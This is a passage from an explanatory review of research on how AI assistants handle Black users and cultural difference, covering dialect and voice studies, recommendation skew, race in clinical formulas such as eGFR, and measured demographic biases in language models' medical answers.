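The agents in that experiment had no voice, but *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) tested both text and speech. The study used 100 ready-made conversations between a user and someone in a helping role, such as a doctor, a teacher or a shop assistant. Three language models rewrote the helper's lines in AAE at low, medium and high strength, which produced nine text chatbots to compare with one in SAE. The rewrites were supposed to keep the content of the replies the same.

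Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and used it frequently rated the text versions. They gave the SAE chatbot the best scores on every characteristic, and its lead was especially clear on trustworthiness and fit for its role. The version with the strongest AAE scored worst. It relied heavily on respelling words to imitate pronunciation, averaging more than three such changes per reply. Finch and colleagues had asked the models to write as a middle-aged African American woman, but raters noted that most replies sounded like a young man.

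For the spoken versions, a speech synthesiser imitated a short recording of an African American speaker. Eight raters heard that voice read the SAE replies and the three strengths of AAE, and compared it with a Standard American voice reading SAE. This time the African American voice reading SAE did best. Raters found it more like themselves, easier to communicate with and better suited to its role than the Standard American voice, and were more willing to engage with it. The African American voice using a little AAE also beat the Standard American voice on warmth and similarity to the rater, but strong AAE again scored badly.

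The gains were modest, and the African American voice was less clear. Only eight people judged the conversations, which were recordings with somebody else as the user. Each accent had a single voice, so some raters may have preferred a speaker rather than an accent. Finch and colleagues note that speech synthesisers are trained mostly on SAE, which may explain the loss of clarity.

Finch and colleagues used models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all from 2024), and Basoah and colleagues used the even older GPT-4. Current models may write AAE that sounds less like caricature, which could narrow the gap, but this would not satisfy the participant who objected to non-Black programmers.

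In a study by Ravi and colleagues, 33 schoolteachers at a workshop worked in groups of three to plan how to survive a sinking ship, with help from a talking agent called Phoenix. Phoenix had a British, an Indian or an African American accent depending on the group, but its language model and instructions stayed the same. Teachers' ratings of its competence, manners and personality did not differ significantly between accents.

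Their drawings of Phoenix did differ. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British voice drew a machine, while 12 of the 17 who heard the Indian or African American voice drew a person. Ravi and colleagues conclude that accent shaped the role Phoenix took on in a group. They analysed one group from each condition. The group with the British voice treated Phoenix as a tool, and the group with the Indian voice treated it as a colleague. The group with the African American voice first deferred to Phoenix as an authority, then lost patience when it kept getting their list wrong.

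These differences support only tentative conclusions. A technical fault left two of the four groups assigned the African American voice without sound, so only six people heard it. Each accent also had its own room and researcher, and either could have affected how a group treated Phoenix. The study also doesn't test whether people do better with a voice like their own, since only one of the 33 teachers was African American.

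### The accents on sale

*It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular synthetic voice services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, as they stood in 2024. The study covered the five English accents that both services offered: African, American, Australian, British and Indian. African American was not among them. The "African" label covered a whole continent, but all of ElevenLabs' African voices were Nigerian.

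Michel and colleagues played the voices to 250 people whose accent matched the label, without telling them about the match, and asked which of the five accents they heard. The table shows how often listeners agreed with the label.

| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

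Most people who heard ElevenLabs' Indian, African or Australian voices thought they were British or American. Yet these voices scored well for naturalness and clarity, and across the two services the scores did not differ significantly by accent. A company that tested only for quality would have missed the problem. The services have probably improved since 2024, but testers still need to ask listeners from the community whether the accent is theirs.

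An accent can also be recognisable and still wrong. Michel and colleagues interviewed 26 people, including an Indian participant who had tried the only Indian accent a voice assistant offered. The participant said that anyone would recognise the accent as Indian, but that it sounded nothing like their own speech and sometimes "feels like mockery". They went back to the default voice because they had no good alternative, but the company's usage data would record this as a preference for the default.

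Prestige came up in the same interviews. Michel and colleagues made synthetic copies of their participants' voices. Some copies weakened the speaker's accent, which a few people liked. They described the smoother version as something to aspire to and could imagine using it for a presentation.

### Why people might ask for a Black voice and still prefer SAE text

These results seem to contradict the focus groups, in which most participants wanted the assistant to represent Black culture in some way. Much of the conflict disappears when voice and wording are considered separately. The woman who asked for Black women's voices did not ask for AAE grammar, and Basoah and colleagues tested wording without any voice. The same person can want a Black voice and dislike reading AAE from a chatbot. Only Finch and colleagues' experiment varied both here, and its best combination was an African American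 voice with SAE wording. This explanation has the most direct support, but that support comes from eight raters and two voices.

The older adults in the focus groups pictured a Black-voiced assistant that nobody had built, and each could imagine a good one. Participants in the experiments had to judge what GPT-4 or a 2024 speech synthesiser actually produced. This is a better distinction than the one between what people say they want and what they do, which the data don't support for AAE speakers. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, AAE speakers' stated choice favoured SAE more strongly than their behaviour did.

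That leaves three possible reasons for disliking AAE from a machine. The imitation may be poor. People may be used to machines that speak SAE, as one participant implied by saying the SAE agent sounded "like an actual AI". Or they may feel that a machine shouldn't speak AAE, however well it does so, because the dialect belongs to people who share a history. Participants' comments include examples of all three, but the ratings can't be used to distinguish between them. The poor scores for strong AAE fit each reason, since stronger AAE is harder to imitate, less familiar from a machine and more presumptuous.

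Researchers could separate these reasons by changing who writes the replies and how long people use the system. If AAE speakers still preferred SAE to replies written by a skilled AAE-speaking author, poor imitation could not fully explain the preference. If the preference faded after a month of daily use, habit would be a likely cause. If people object to machines speaking AAE at all, the preference should remain after both changes. The study would also need older participants, because the people who asked for Black voices were older adults and Finch and colleagues' raters were students.

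This uncertainty is no reason to delay better recognition. A company can build a recogniser that understands AAE without making the assistant reply in it, and SAE speakers need not lose anything. For replies, the evidence favours offering several well-made Black voices and keeping SAE wording unless the user asks for something else, since most speakers in these experiments did not prefer to be answered in AAE.

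## Books, music and metaphors: whose culture the assistant draws on

A company has to choose its assistant's voice, but it can leave the choice of individual books and songs to a program that picks from a catalogue, or to a language model that names titles from its training text. Either process can heavily favour one culture without anyone intending it, as the random draw of canonical novels for the exercise video did.

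### A random draw from a skewed catalogue

Suppose that Black authors wrote 5% of the books in a large library (an invented figure). A program that picks four books at random will return none by a Black author about 81% of the time, because 0.95 multiplied by itself four times is 0.81. In general, if a community's works make up a share *p* of the catalogue, a random selection of *n* works contains *np* of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

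$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

A longer list makes a complete absence less likely, but the proportion stays at 5%. The program already treats every book alike, so making it fairer would not help.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested whether language models that recommend research papers favour men, White scholars or scholars from developed countries, and found no significant preference for any of them. Men dominate the field, and the gender split among recommended authors was almost identical to the real one, so the models reproduced the imbalance without significantly favouring men.

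Book catalogues lean towards English partly because of how people compile them. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tests how well AI agents recommend books, using a catalogue of 20,000 books from Wikidata, an open database. English is the language of 83.2% of the records, and 41.5% list the United States as the country of origin. Some of this skew comes from the researchers' rule that every book must have an English title. *MajinBook* (2025), a much larger catalogue that relies on the book-review site Goodreads, has a similar share of English (82.9%), and suggests that Goodreads may hold sparser records for books from outside the English-speaking world. Sparse records matter because a search by genre can't find a book whose record has no genre.

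Music has the same problem. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a month of listening by 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer. MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia, listed the artist's country for 76% of what French users played but only 38% of what Brazilian users played. It had no genre for Jul, a rapper among Deezer's most-streamed artists in France. A company that used these labels to promote Brazilian music could overlook much of what Brazilians already listen to.

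### Training text, popularity and prestige

A language model can suggest a book that no catalogue lists, but it can reproduce details from some books far more accurately than from others. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 571 works of fiction. The researchers took 100 short passages from each book, removed the only character name in each passage, and asked the model to supply it. One of the researchers tried the same task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong, so a high score suggests that the model had memorised the text.

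GPT-4 gave the right name 24.4% of the time for novels published before 1923 (62% for *Pride and Prejudice*), but only 1.7% of the time for novels by Black authors. Race can't be the whole explanation, because bestsellers (3.3%) and Pulitzer Prize nominees (2.6%) did little better. Copyright probably matters more. The early novels are free to copy, and GPT-4 tended to do better on those whose phrases appeared more often in Google search results (a correlation of 0.74). These novels came from Project Gutenberg, which also supplied the novels for the exercise video. Newer models have surely been trained on a wider range of text, and a model can recommend a book without memorising it, but books that people have copied and discussed for a century still have an advantage.

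Recommenders that learn from users' behaviour give popular works another advantage. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) defines *popularity bias* as recommending popular items disproportionately, often at the expense of obscure ones that might suit the user. The bias can reinforce itself, because people see the songs at the top of a list first and play them more, and those plays keep the songs there. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated this loop for music and found that most recommenders reduced the share of artists from the listener's own country. Over time, listeners in less represented countries such as Finland lost the most. This may not hold everywhere, since Matrosova and colleagues found that the same two algorithms could favour or disfavour local music depending on the data and on how many tracks they recommended.

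Language models may weaken popularity bias, but the evidence is mixed. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models often show less of it than traditional recommenders. *EchoTrace* (2026) tested three recommenders that use language models in different ways, and two increased the bias. The third did not, possibly because between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were unreliable or didn't exist.

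Models also pick up critics' opinions. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which film in each of a series of pairs they preferred. When one film was a critics' favourite with modest ticket sales and the other was a box-office hit that critics had ignored, the models chose the critics' favourite 66% to 88% of the time. The hits had about twelve times as many votes on the film site IMDb, so exposure alone would predict the opposite result.

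This preference doesn't simply favour Hollywood. Only 12 of the 80 critics' favourites were in English, compared with 69 of the 80 hits, and the models' top five included films from Japan, India and France. A default that favours critically acclaimed films can therefore cover more countries while still reflecting the taste of a fairly small group of critics. The preference may matter less in daily use than these figures suggest. When Jee and Shaw asked for a recommendation for a general audience instead, the new rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones (about 0.3).

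### Answers when nobody mentions a culture

Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a French model, for the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other musicians. Most of the musicians they named were from Western countries, above all the United States, and almost none were from Asia or Africa. Asking in Chinese or Spanish made little difference. "Top" partly means "most famous", and Kruspe acknowledges that many users may expect a list of famous musicians. The result is more troubling if a developer uses the same model to choose what music to play.

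The sameness extends to wording. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river. Some replies offered several metaphors, and sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in fewer than a fifth of the total. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), had described two main clusters of such replies, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant image and many rare ones.

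Switching to another company's assistant will therefore do little to avoid river metaphors for time. But rivers don't belong to any one culture, and neither paper collected metaphors from people, who might also mostly write about rivers. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably widened the range of answers, and a company could change the prompt without retraining its model.

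*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) summarises Culture-Gen, a study that measured whose culture appears when models write about eight topics. When the prompt named no culture, the answers were closest to those for Western regions. When it named one, the models used the word "traditional" far more often for non-Western cultures, so even an answer about the right culture may make it sound like a thing of the past.

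Language models sometimes skew towards Asia rather than the West. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models picked a successful country to write about. People chose Asian countries 47% of the time, compared with 57% to 100% for the models. Another 8% of people chose an African country, but only one model ever did. The clearest difference in this task was that people's answers varied more.

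### What changes when the user states an identity

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven language models to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or through places and activities associated with a racial group, and others gave no clue. Stating a race had a large effect on the recommendations. Hints had a smaller effect, and hints from dialect alone often had no significant effect.

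When a prompt gave no clue about the user's race, GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12% Black. The researchers then asked the model whether race had influenced its answer. For Black users, the recommended neighbourhoods averaged 36% Black when the reply was yes, and still 16% when it was no. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, which suggests that the answers for users of unknown race already suited White users best.

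Kantharuban and colleagues did not test media recommendations, where a bad suggestion matters less than it does in choosing where to live. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested film recommendations in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, a list of 500 highly rated films and asked it to choose 20 for a user, providing at most one fact about that user. The table shows how many of its choices were Western, meaning mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand.

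| Description of the user | Western films |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a German" | 91.3% |
| "a Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |
| "an African" | 96.0% |

Andre and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards Western films, but they don't report how many of the 500 films were Western. If about 91% were, the answer for an unknown user would be no more Western than a random draw from the list. The differences between users are stronger evidence, because everyone's films came from the same list. The model clearly used nationality, and its choices changed much more for a Japanese user than for a Muslim one.

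The figure for "an African" looks like a mistake, and Andre and colleagues treat it as an anomaly. Another possible explanation is simply that the list held hardly any African films, so the model had almost nothing to move towards.

Gender also affected the recommendations. Action films made up 35% of the films a smaller version of Gemma recommended for an unknown user, 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". Some girls would welcome fewer action films, but a girl who loves them would get a worse list for having mentioned her gender. In a separate test on the larger model, adding that the user was an action-film fan generally made the lists for different identities more similar.

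A model's answers can also depend on how a user's identity is signaled. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. Signals of the same race often changed the answers in different ways, and the effects of AAE had the least in common with those of the other signals. The prompts asked for advice, not films, but the result is a reason not to assume that "a Japanese" and a user with a Japanese name would get the same list of films.

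### Guessing one person's taste from a group

Inferring taste from identity remains a problem even when the group statistics are accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a music service has 1,000 listeners, 100 of whom belong to a particular community. Gospel appeals to 40% of the community and 15% of all listeners, so it has 40 fans inside the community and 110 outside it.

Members of the community are more than twice as likely as the average listener to enjoy gospel. But if the service recommends gospel to every member, it pleases 40 people and gets it wrong for the other 60. It also misses 110 of the 150 gospel fans because they are outside the community.

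Now suppose the service asks everyone for a favourite singer. One gospel singer is the favourite of 30% of gospel fans and 2% of everybody else, which is 45 fans and 17 others. Among those 62 people, the share who like gospel is

$$\frac{45}{45 + 17} \approx 73\%$$

One stated favourite is therefore much better evidence than the group label (73% against 40%), and it works just as well for fans outside the community. But naming a singer whom almost everyone likes would be weaker evidence than the label.

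People's listening varies at least as much within groups as between them. Among Deezer's users in France, Germany and Brazil, Matrosova and colleagues found some who played no music from their own country, some who played nothing else and many in between, so knowing that someone lives in Brazil doesn't establish how much Brazilian music they play.

People will often say what they want if someone asks. Narasimhan and Narasimhan cite 11,348 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Those looking for a film volunteered 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin, and gave another 52% in answer to a question. AI agents don't always ask, however. In the book test, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded almost every time when a simulated user stated every requirement at once, but less than half the time when it had to ask for some of them. Instructing it to ask first raised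 its success rate by 59 percentage points on a subset of those tasks. Real users may have less patience for questions, and a taste in novels is harder to put into words than a publication date.

Using a listening history instead of asking the questions can bring the skew back. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had three language models describe the taste of 64 Deezer employees from their most-played tracks. The employees rated how well each description fitted them. Descriptions based on more rap got lower ratings, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the listeners' tastes, while those based on more metal got higher ratings.

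### Where group knowledge is useful

There is still a case for guessing from a user's group, since a new user has no history and may not want to answer questions. In the invented example, gospel has a 40% chance of pleasing a new member of the community and a 15% chance of pleasing a listener picked at random. Ignoring identity also leaves the existing default in place. Kantharuban and colleagues found that this default can already fit White users best, while others have to reveal more about themselves to get an equally good answer.

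But 40% justifies suggesting gospel first only if no other genre is more popular. If 55% of the community likes pop, pop is still the safer first suggestion. A screen can avoid the choice by showing everyone gospel among ten other genres. Few people will listen to a voice assistant read out a list of ten, so its first guess matters more and asking the user a quick question is more useful.

Group knowledge is most useful for building the catalogue. Personalisation can only rearrange the works already in it, so if the service has no gospel, even a perfect model of each listener's taste will fail all 150 fans. Adding gospel serves all of them, including the 110 whose identity wouldn't have suggested they liked it, without pushing it on the 60 members who dislike it. The company has to pay for the recordings, label them properly and keep its ranking from burying them under more popular songs.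 To find out what is missing, it can survey what the community as a whole listens to or get help from librarians and musicians, without knowing any particular user's race.

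## Advice for a particular community: health, food and family

An assistant needs better reasons for varying its advice by community than for varying its playlists, because bad advice can be harder to notice. Someone who dislikes gospel notices at once when an assistant plays it and asks for something else, but someone who gets bad advice about their heart may not find out for years.

Most advice has three layers. *General facts*, such as the high salt content of smoked sausage, hold for everyone. *Personal facts* concern someone's body or circumstances, such as how healthy their kidneys are or how much they can spend on food. *Priorities* are what the person values, and they determine which of several safe options is best.

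### Cutting the salt in a family recipe

Green and colleagues described a heart patient asking a future assistant how to cut the salt in a favourite dish without losing its character. Suppose the dish is gumbo, a thick stew from Louisiana, made the way the patient's mother made it.

The general facts include where the salt in a dish comes from. In a typical gumbo, most of it comes from the smoked sausage, the stock and the seasoning blend, and very little from the browned flour and the okra. An assistant that gave a Black user a different salt content for sausage would be wrong. Knowledge of the cuisine is general too, since a White user who asks about the same recipe needs it just as much. An assistant with this knowledge can suggest browning the flour for longer, or adding more onion, celery and cayenne, to make up for lost flavour, while one without it may turn the dish into a bland chicken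 soup.

The right advice also depends on the user's circumstances. The user's doctor may have set a daily salt limit. Many salt substitutes replace sodium with potassium, which can be dangerous for people who have kidney disease or take certain blood pressure drugs. Low-salt stock may cost more, or the nearest shop may not sell it. An assistant can't infer these details from the user's race, but the user can give most of them in a sentence.

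The remaining consideration is the user's priorities. One person might give up the sausage as long as the dark, toasted flavour stays. A sibling who grew up eating the same gumbo might insist on the sausage and accept a smaller bowl, or keep the original recipe for one holiday a year and cut salt from everything else. All these plans could meet the same medical limit, and the assistant can't choose between them by identifying the family's community.

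### Why the kidney formula no longer asks about race

Whether a potassium-based salt substitute is safe depends partly on how well the user's kidneys work. Until 2021, the usual American formula for estimating kidney function included the patient's race. Some focus group participants wanted race-specific medical advice, and this formula is the best-documented example of it.

Doctors seldom measure kidney function directly. Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, and healthy kidneys remove it from the blood, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are filtering badly. A formula converts the level into an estimated filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. For a man with a creatinine level *S* above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula was

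$$\text{eGFR}_{2009} = 141 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.9929^{\text{age}} \times 1.159 \ \text{(if Black)}$$

The last factor raised a Black patient's result by 15.9%. The formula's developers included it because Black participants in their studies had more creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. Doctors often attribute this to greater muscle mass, an explanation that *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes as a conjecture.

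In July 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force to reconsider the factor. After ten months' work it recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to a new formula, fitted to the data without race, according to the review *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. For the same man, the new version is

$$\text{eGFR}_{2021} = 142 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

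The old formula gave a 60-year-old White man with a creatinine level of 1.4 an eGFR of 54, and a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine level an eGFR of 62. An eGFR that stays below 60 usually counts as chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test result could lead to a diagnosis for only the White man. The new formula gives both men 58.

Critics of the old race factor argued that race is a social category, not a biological one. The formula accepted only "Black" or "not Black", so it made the same adjustment for a Black bodybuilder and a frail Black man of 80. But formulas without race still made errors. The developers compared several formulas with direct measurements in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error for each group, in millilitres per minute.

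| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race factor simply left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula's estimates are off by about as much for Black patients as the old one's, but in the opposite direction. They are off by more than before for everyone else, so the difference in error between the groups grew. The case for the new formula therefore depends partly on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug.

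A further blood test can reduce both errors. Without race, formulas that combine creatinine with cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, were more accurate than the creatinine formula and left smaller differences between the groups. Race had been a proxy for something about the body, and it became much less useful once the formulas included a better measurement. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024), a review of such formulas, cites two studies in which the accuracy of cystatin C formulas did not depend on patients' race.

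### What a race-blind answer can miss

An assistant that ignored race would still fail some kidney patients. The old formula for estimating kidney function included race and made many Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so some of them started accumulating time on the transplant waiting list too late. Since January 2023, American hospitals have had to identify the patients affected and backdate their waiting time, as HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains to patients. A Black patient who asks an assistant about the waiting list needs to hear about this policy, which doesn't apply to White patients.

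HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) summarises a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, 21,119 of whom were credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time under the correction. The policy's introduction coincided with a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. But the policy depends on old records. At the hospital described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), 104 of the 274 eligible Black patients lacked the necessary laboratory results. An assistant could help by telling patients early which records to look for.

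Race can also improve a prediction when other information is poor. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model that predicts the risk of colorectal cancer partly from family history. The quality of that information varied by race. An empty family history might mean that no relative had cancer, or that nobody had diagnosed or recorded it. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and raised the share of Black participants among those flagged as high-risk. Without race, the model would have underestimated the risk for some of them.

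The kidney and cancer examples fit a single rule. Let *Y* be the outcome to predict, *X* the information about the patient and *G* the patient's group. The group adds nothing to the prediction if

$$P(Y \mid X, G) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Using cystatin C brings kidney formulas closer to meeting this condition, but the condition fails when family history is poorly recorded. An assistant has an advantage over a formula because it can improve *X* by asking questions. For example, it can ask whether the user's parents ever had a colonoscopy before relying on a statistic about the user's race.

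Even a formula with no race in it can contain assumptions about race. A spirometer measures how much air someone can blow out in one second, and doctors compare the result with the volume they expect for the person's age, sex and height. The 2012 standards also took race into account and expected less from Black patients, whose average is lower. In 2022 a single standard, which gives equal weight to four racial groups, replaced them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, calculated how far the new standard moves the expected volume for Black adults towards the old one for White adults:

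$$\phi = \frac{\text{new standard} - \text{old Black standard}}{\text{old White standard} - \text{old Black standard}}$$

They found a value of about 62%. If the old standards for two people of the same height were 3.0 and 3.5 litres (invented figures), the new standard would be about 3.31 litres. Using it therefore amounts to assuming that pollution, dangerous work and other harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap. Doctors will still miss some lung disease in Black patients if the true share is higher, and will tell some healthy people that they are ill if it is lower.

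The right standard may also depend on what it is used for. A lower expected lung volume makes a Black patient less likely to be diagnosed, but a Black job applicant more likely to pass a breathing test. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that the US cotton dust rules of 1978 required a race adjustment to prevent employers from turning Black applicants away.

Medical societies disagree about whether clinical formulas should include race. By May 2026 they had removed it from formulas for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in their calculators for chest surgery and for fractures from osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes a similar worry among people who build and use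 such models. An assistant therefore needs current information on each formula, because no single rule about using race is correct for all of them.

### What language models do with a patient's race

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, put nine questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. All four models repeated some discredited claim about race, and all four described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and White people. When asked how to calculate kidney function, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, even when the question hadn't mentioned it. GPT-4 correctly denied any racial difference in pain threshold all five times, but Claude sometimes offered a biological explanation for one.

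A model may also use race without mentioning it. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to estimate the kidney filtration rate of 20,000 invented patients, then worked out which formula best reproduced the answers. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients, close to the 15.9% in the abandoned formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher and Gemini 1.5 Pro's only 0.8% higher. This method can catch errors that a direct question would miss, since a model that can state the new formula might still produce estimates that match the old one.

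More recent results on pain are better. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave short patient descriptions to 17 models, some of them in several configurations. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they stated or suggested through a name. By comparison, human doctors in the United States give patients from racial minorities less pain treatment than White patients. In an earlier study that Young and Matthews cite, half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between races.

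In the larger of Young and Matthews's two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Models' pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on strong painkillers is less reassuring, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The tests included cheaper models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may behave differently from their makers' largest models.

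The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's race. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's, though differences in software and prompt format may explain part of this. Rerunning the same prompt can also change a model's answer. Young and Matthews cite a study of six models in which doing so changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions. If 10% of answers change when an audit changes the patient's race, the cause may therefore be variation between runs rather than bias.

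Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), GPT-5 was about equally accurate for patients of every race when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences, but with 108 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five at the usual significance threshold. Problems were clearer when models had to invent the patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 36,000 cases, covering 18 conditions, written by OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both models wrote about Black patients much more often than US disease statistics justified, with median excesses of 44% and 31%. Teaching from such cases could lead medical students to suspect these diseases too readily in Black patients.

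If a company adds an instruction to the system prompt to make its assistant more responsive to communities, the assistant may bring in demographic details that the user never mentioned. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models medical exam questions with or without an extra sentence asking for attention to diversity and equity. The share of answers that brought in a demographic detail missing from the question was 0.7% without the sentence and 33.1% with it. With the sentence, the four leading commercial models did this in about half of their answers.

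Most of these additions were harmless remarks about the population, and overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.8% to 72.0%. But in 2.4% of responses the additions changed the answer, almost always to a wrong one. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck, without mentioning her race. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed her correctly until the researchers added the equity sentence. It then considered disease rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose a different thyroid disease. Rates of added detail ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how the sentence was worded. A safer instruction might tell the model to use what the patient has said and ask about anything missing, though Mardian and Liu did not test that wording.

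### Health information designed for Black users

Tailoring health information usually means changing its examples, sources and presentation, not its medical content. In *Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)*, Bosco, Shojaei and colleagues (2024) asked 15 Black adults aged 56 to 80 to look up local events and information about dementia using all three. The tools were partly working prototypes, and researchers simulated the missing functions. A community advisory board had commented on every design decision.

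Participants wanted plain language, quick answers, credible sources, a way to save and share what they found, and content that fit their community's values. Most of these would help any older user, and without a comparison group the study can't show which requests were particular to Black users. The tools also covered doctors' availability, financial help and nearby events. A list of nearby events is tailored to where the user lives, but it would be equally useful to a White neighbour.

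Bosco and colleagues cite earlier studies in which apps with African American cultural content increased mindfulness and people's confidence about reaching health goals, or improved self-care among patients with particular conditions. They give no effect sizes, so we can't tell from their summary whether the benefit was large enough to justify a separate product. Their own study tested usability and did not track health outcomes. To isolate the effect of cultural content, a trial would have to compare apps with and without it, keeping the medical advice, reminders and human support the same. If blood pressure fell equally in both groups, the reminders might explain the improvement.

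### Parents, marriage and money

Advice about family depends much more on priorities. Suppose a woman asks what to do about her father, who can no longer live alone. Some of the relevant facts are general, such as how to make a home safer against falls. Others are personal, such as his diagnosis, her income, whether she has siblings nearby and which country she lives in, because some countries legally require adult children to support their parents. But she could know all of this and still not know how to weigh her duty to her father against her job, her marriage or his wish to stay in his own house.

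People in different countries tend to weigh such things differently. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model these differences. They started from an international survey whose questions include which qualities children should learn, such as independence or obedience. They used language models to turn respondents' answers into imaginary requests for advice, each with a reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that didn't. Then they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of five countries.

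On 900 everyday dilemmas, the trained models came closer to their countries' scores in a separate study of cultural values. The error fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance. Mentioning one's nationality to an assistant may therefore do little to change the values in its advice, although in the experiment by Andre and colleagues it greatly changed the films recommended to a Japanese user.

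Agarwal and colleagues also showed pairs of replies to people in three countries. Evaluators chose the trained model's reply over the original model's about 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil the figure was 58%, too close to half to rule out chance. The researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the difference in ordinary conversations is probably smaller.

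The evaluators judged which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which advice was better, and someone can recognise a reply as typical and still disagree with it. A woman in Mumbai who asks an assistant about her father may already know what most people around her would do, and be asking because she can't or doesn't want to do it. Advice tuned to the national average would repeat what her relatives have told her.

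National averages also include views that could harm the person asking for advice. Agarwal and colleagues kept survey answers as they were, including those of people who thought men had more right to a job than women. Their models' answers on gender equality changed very little, possibly because earlier safety training counteracted the change. If the answers had changed more, they would have matched survey answers in some countries better, but the models might have advised more daughters to give up work to look after a parent.

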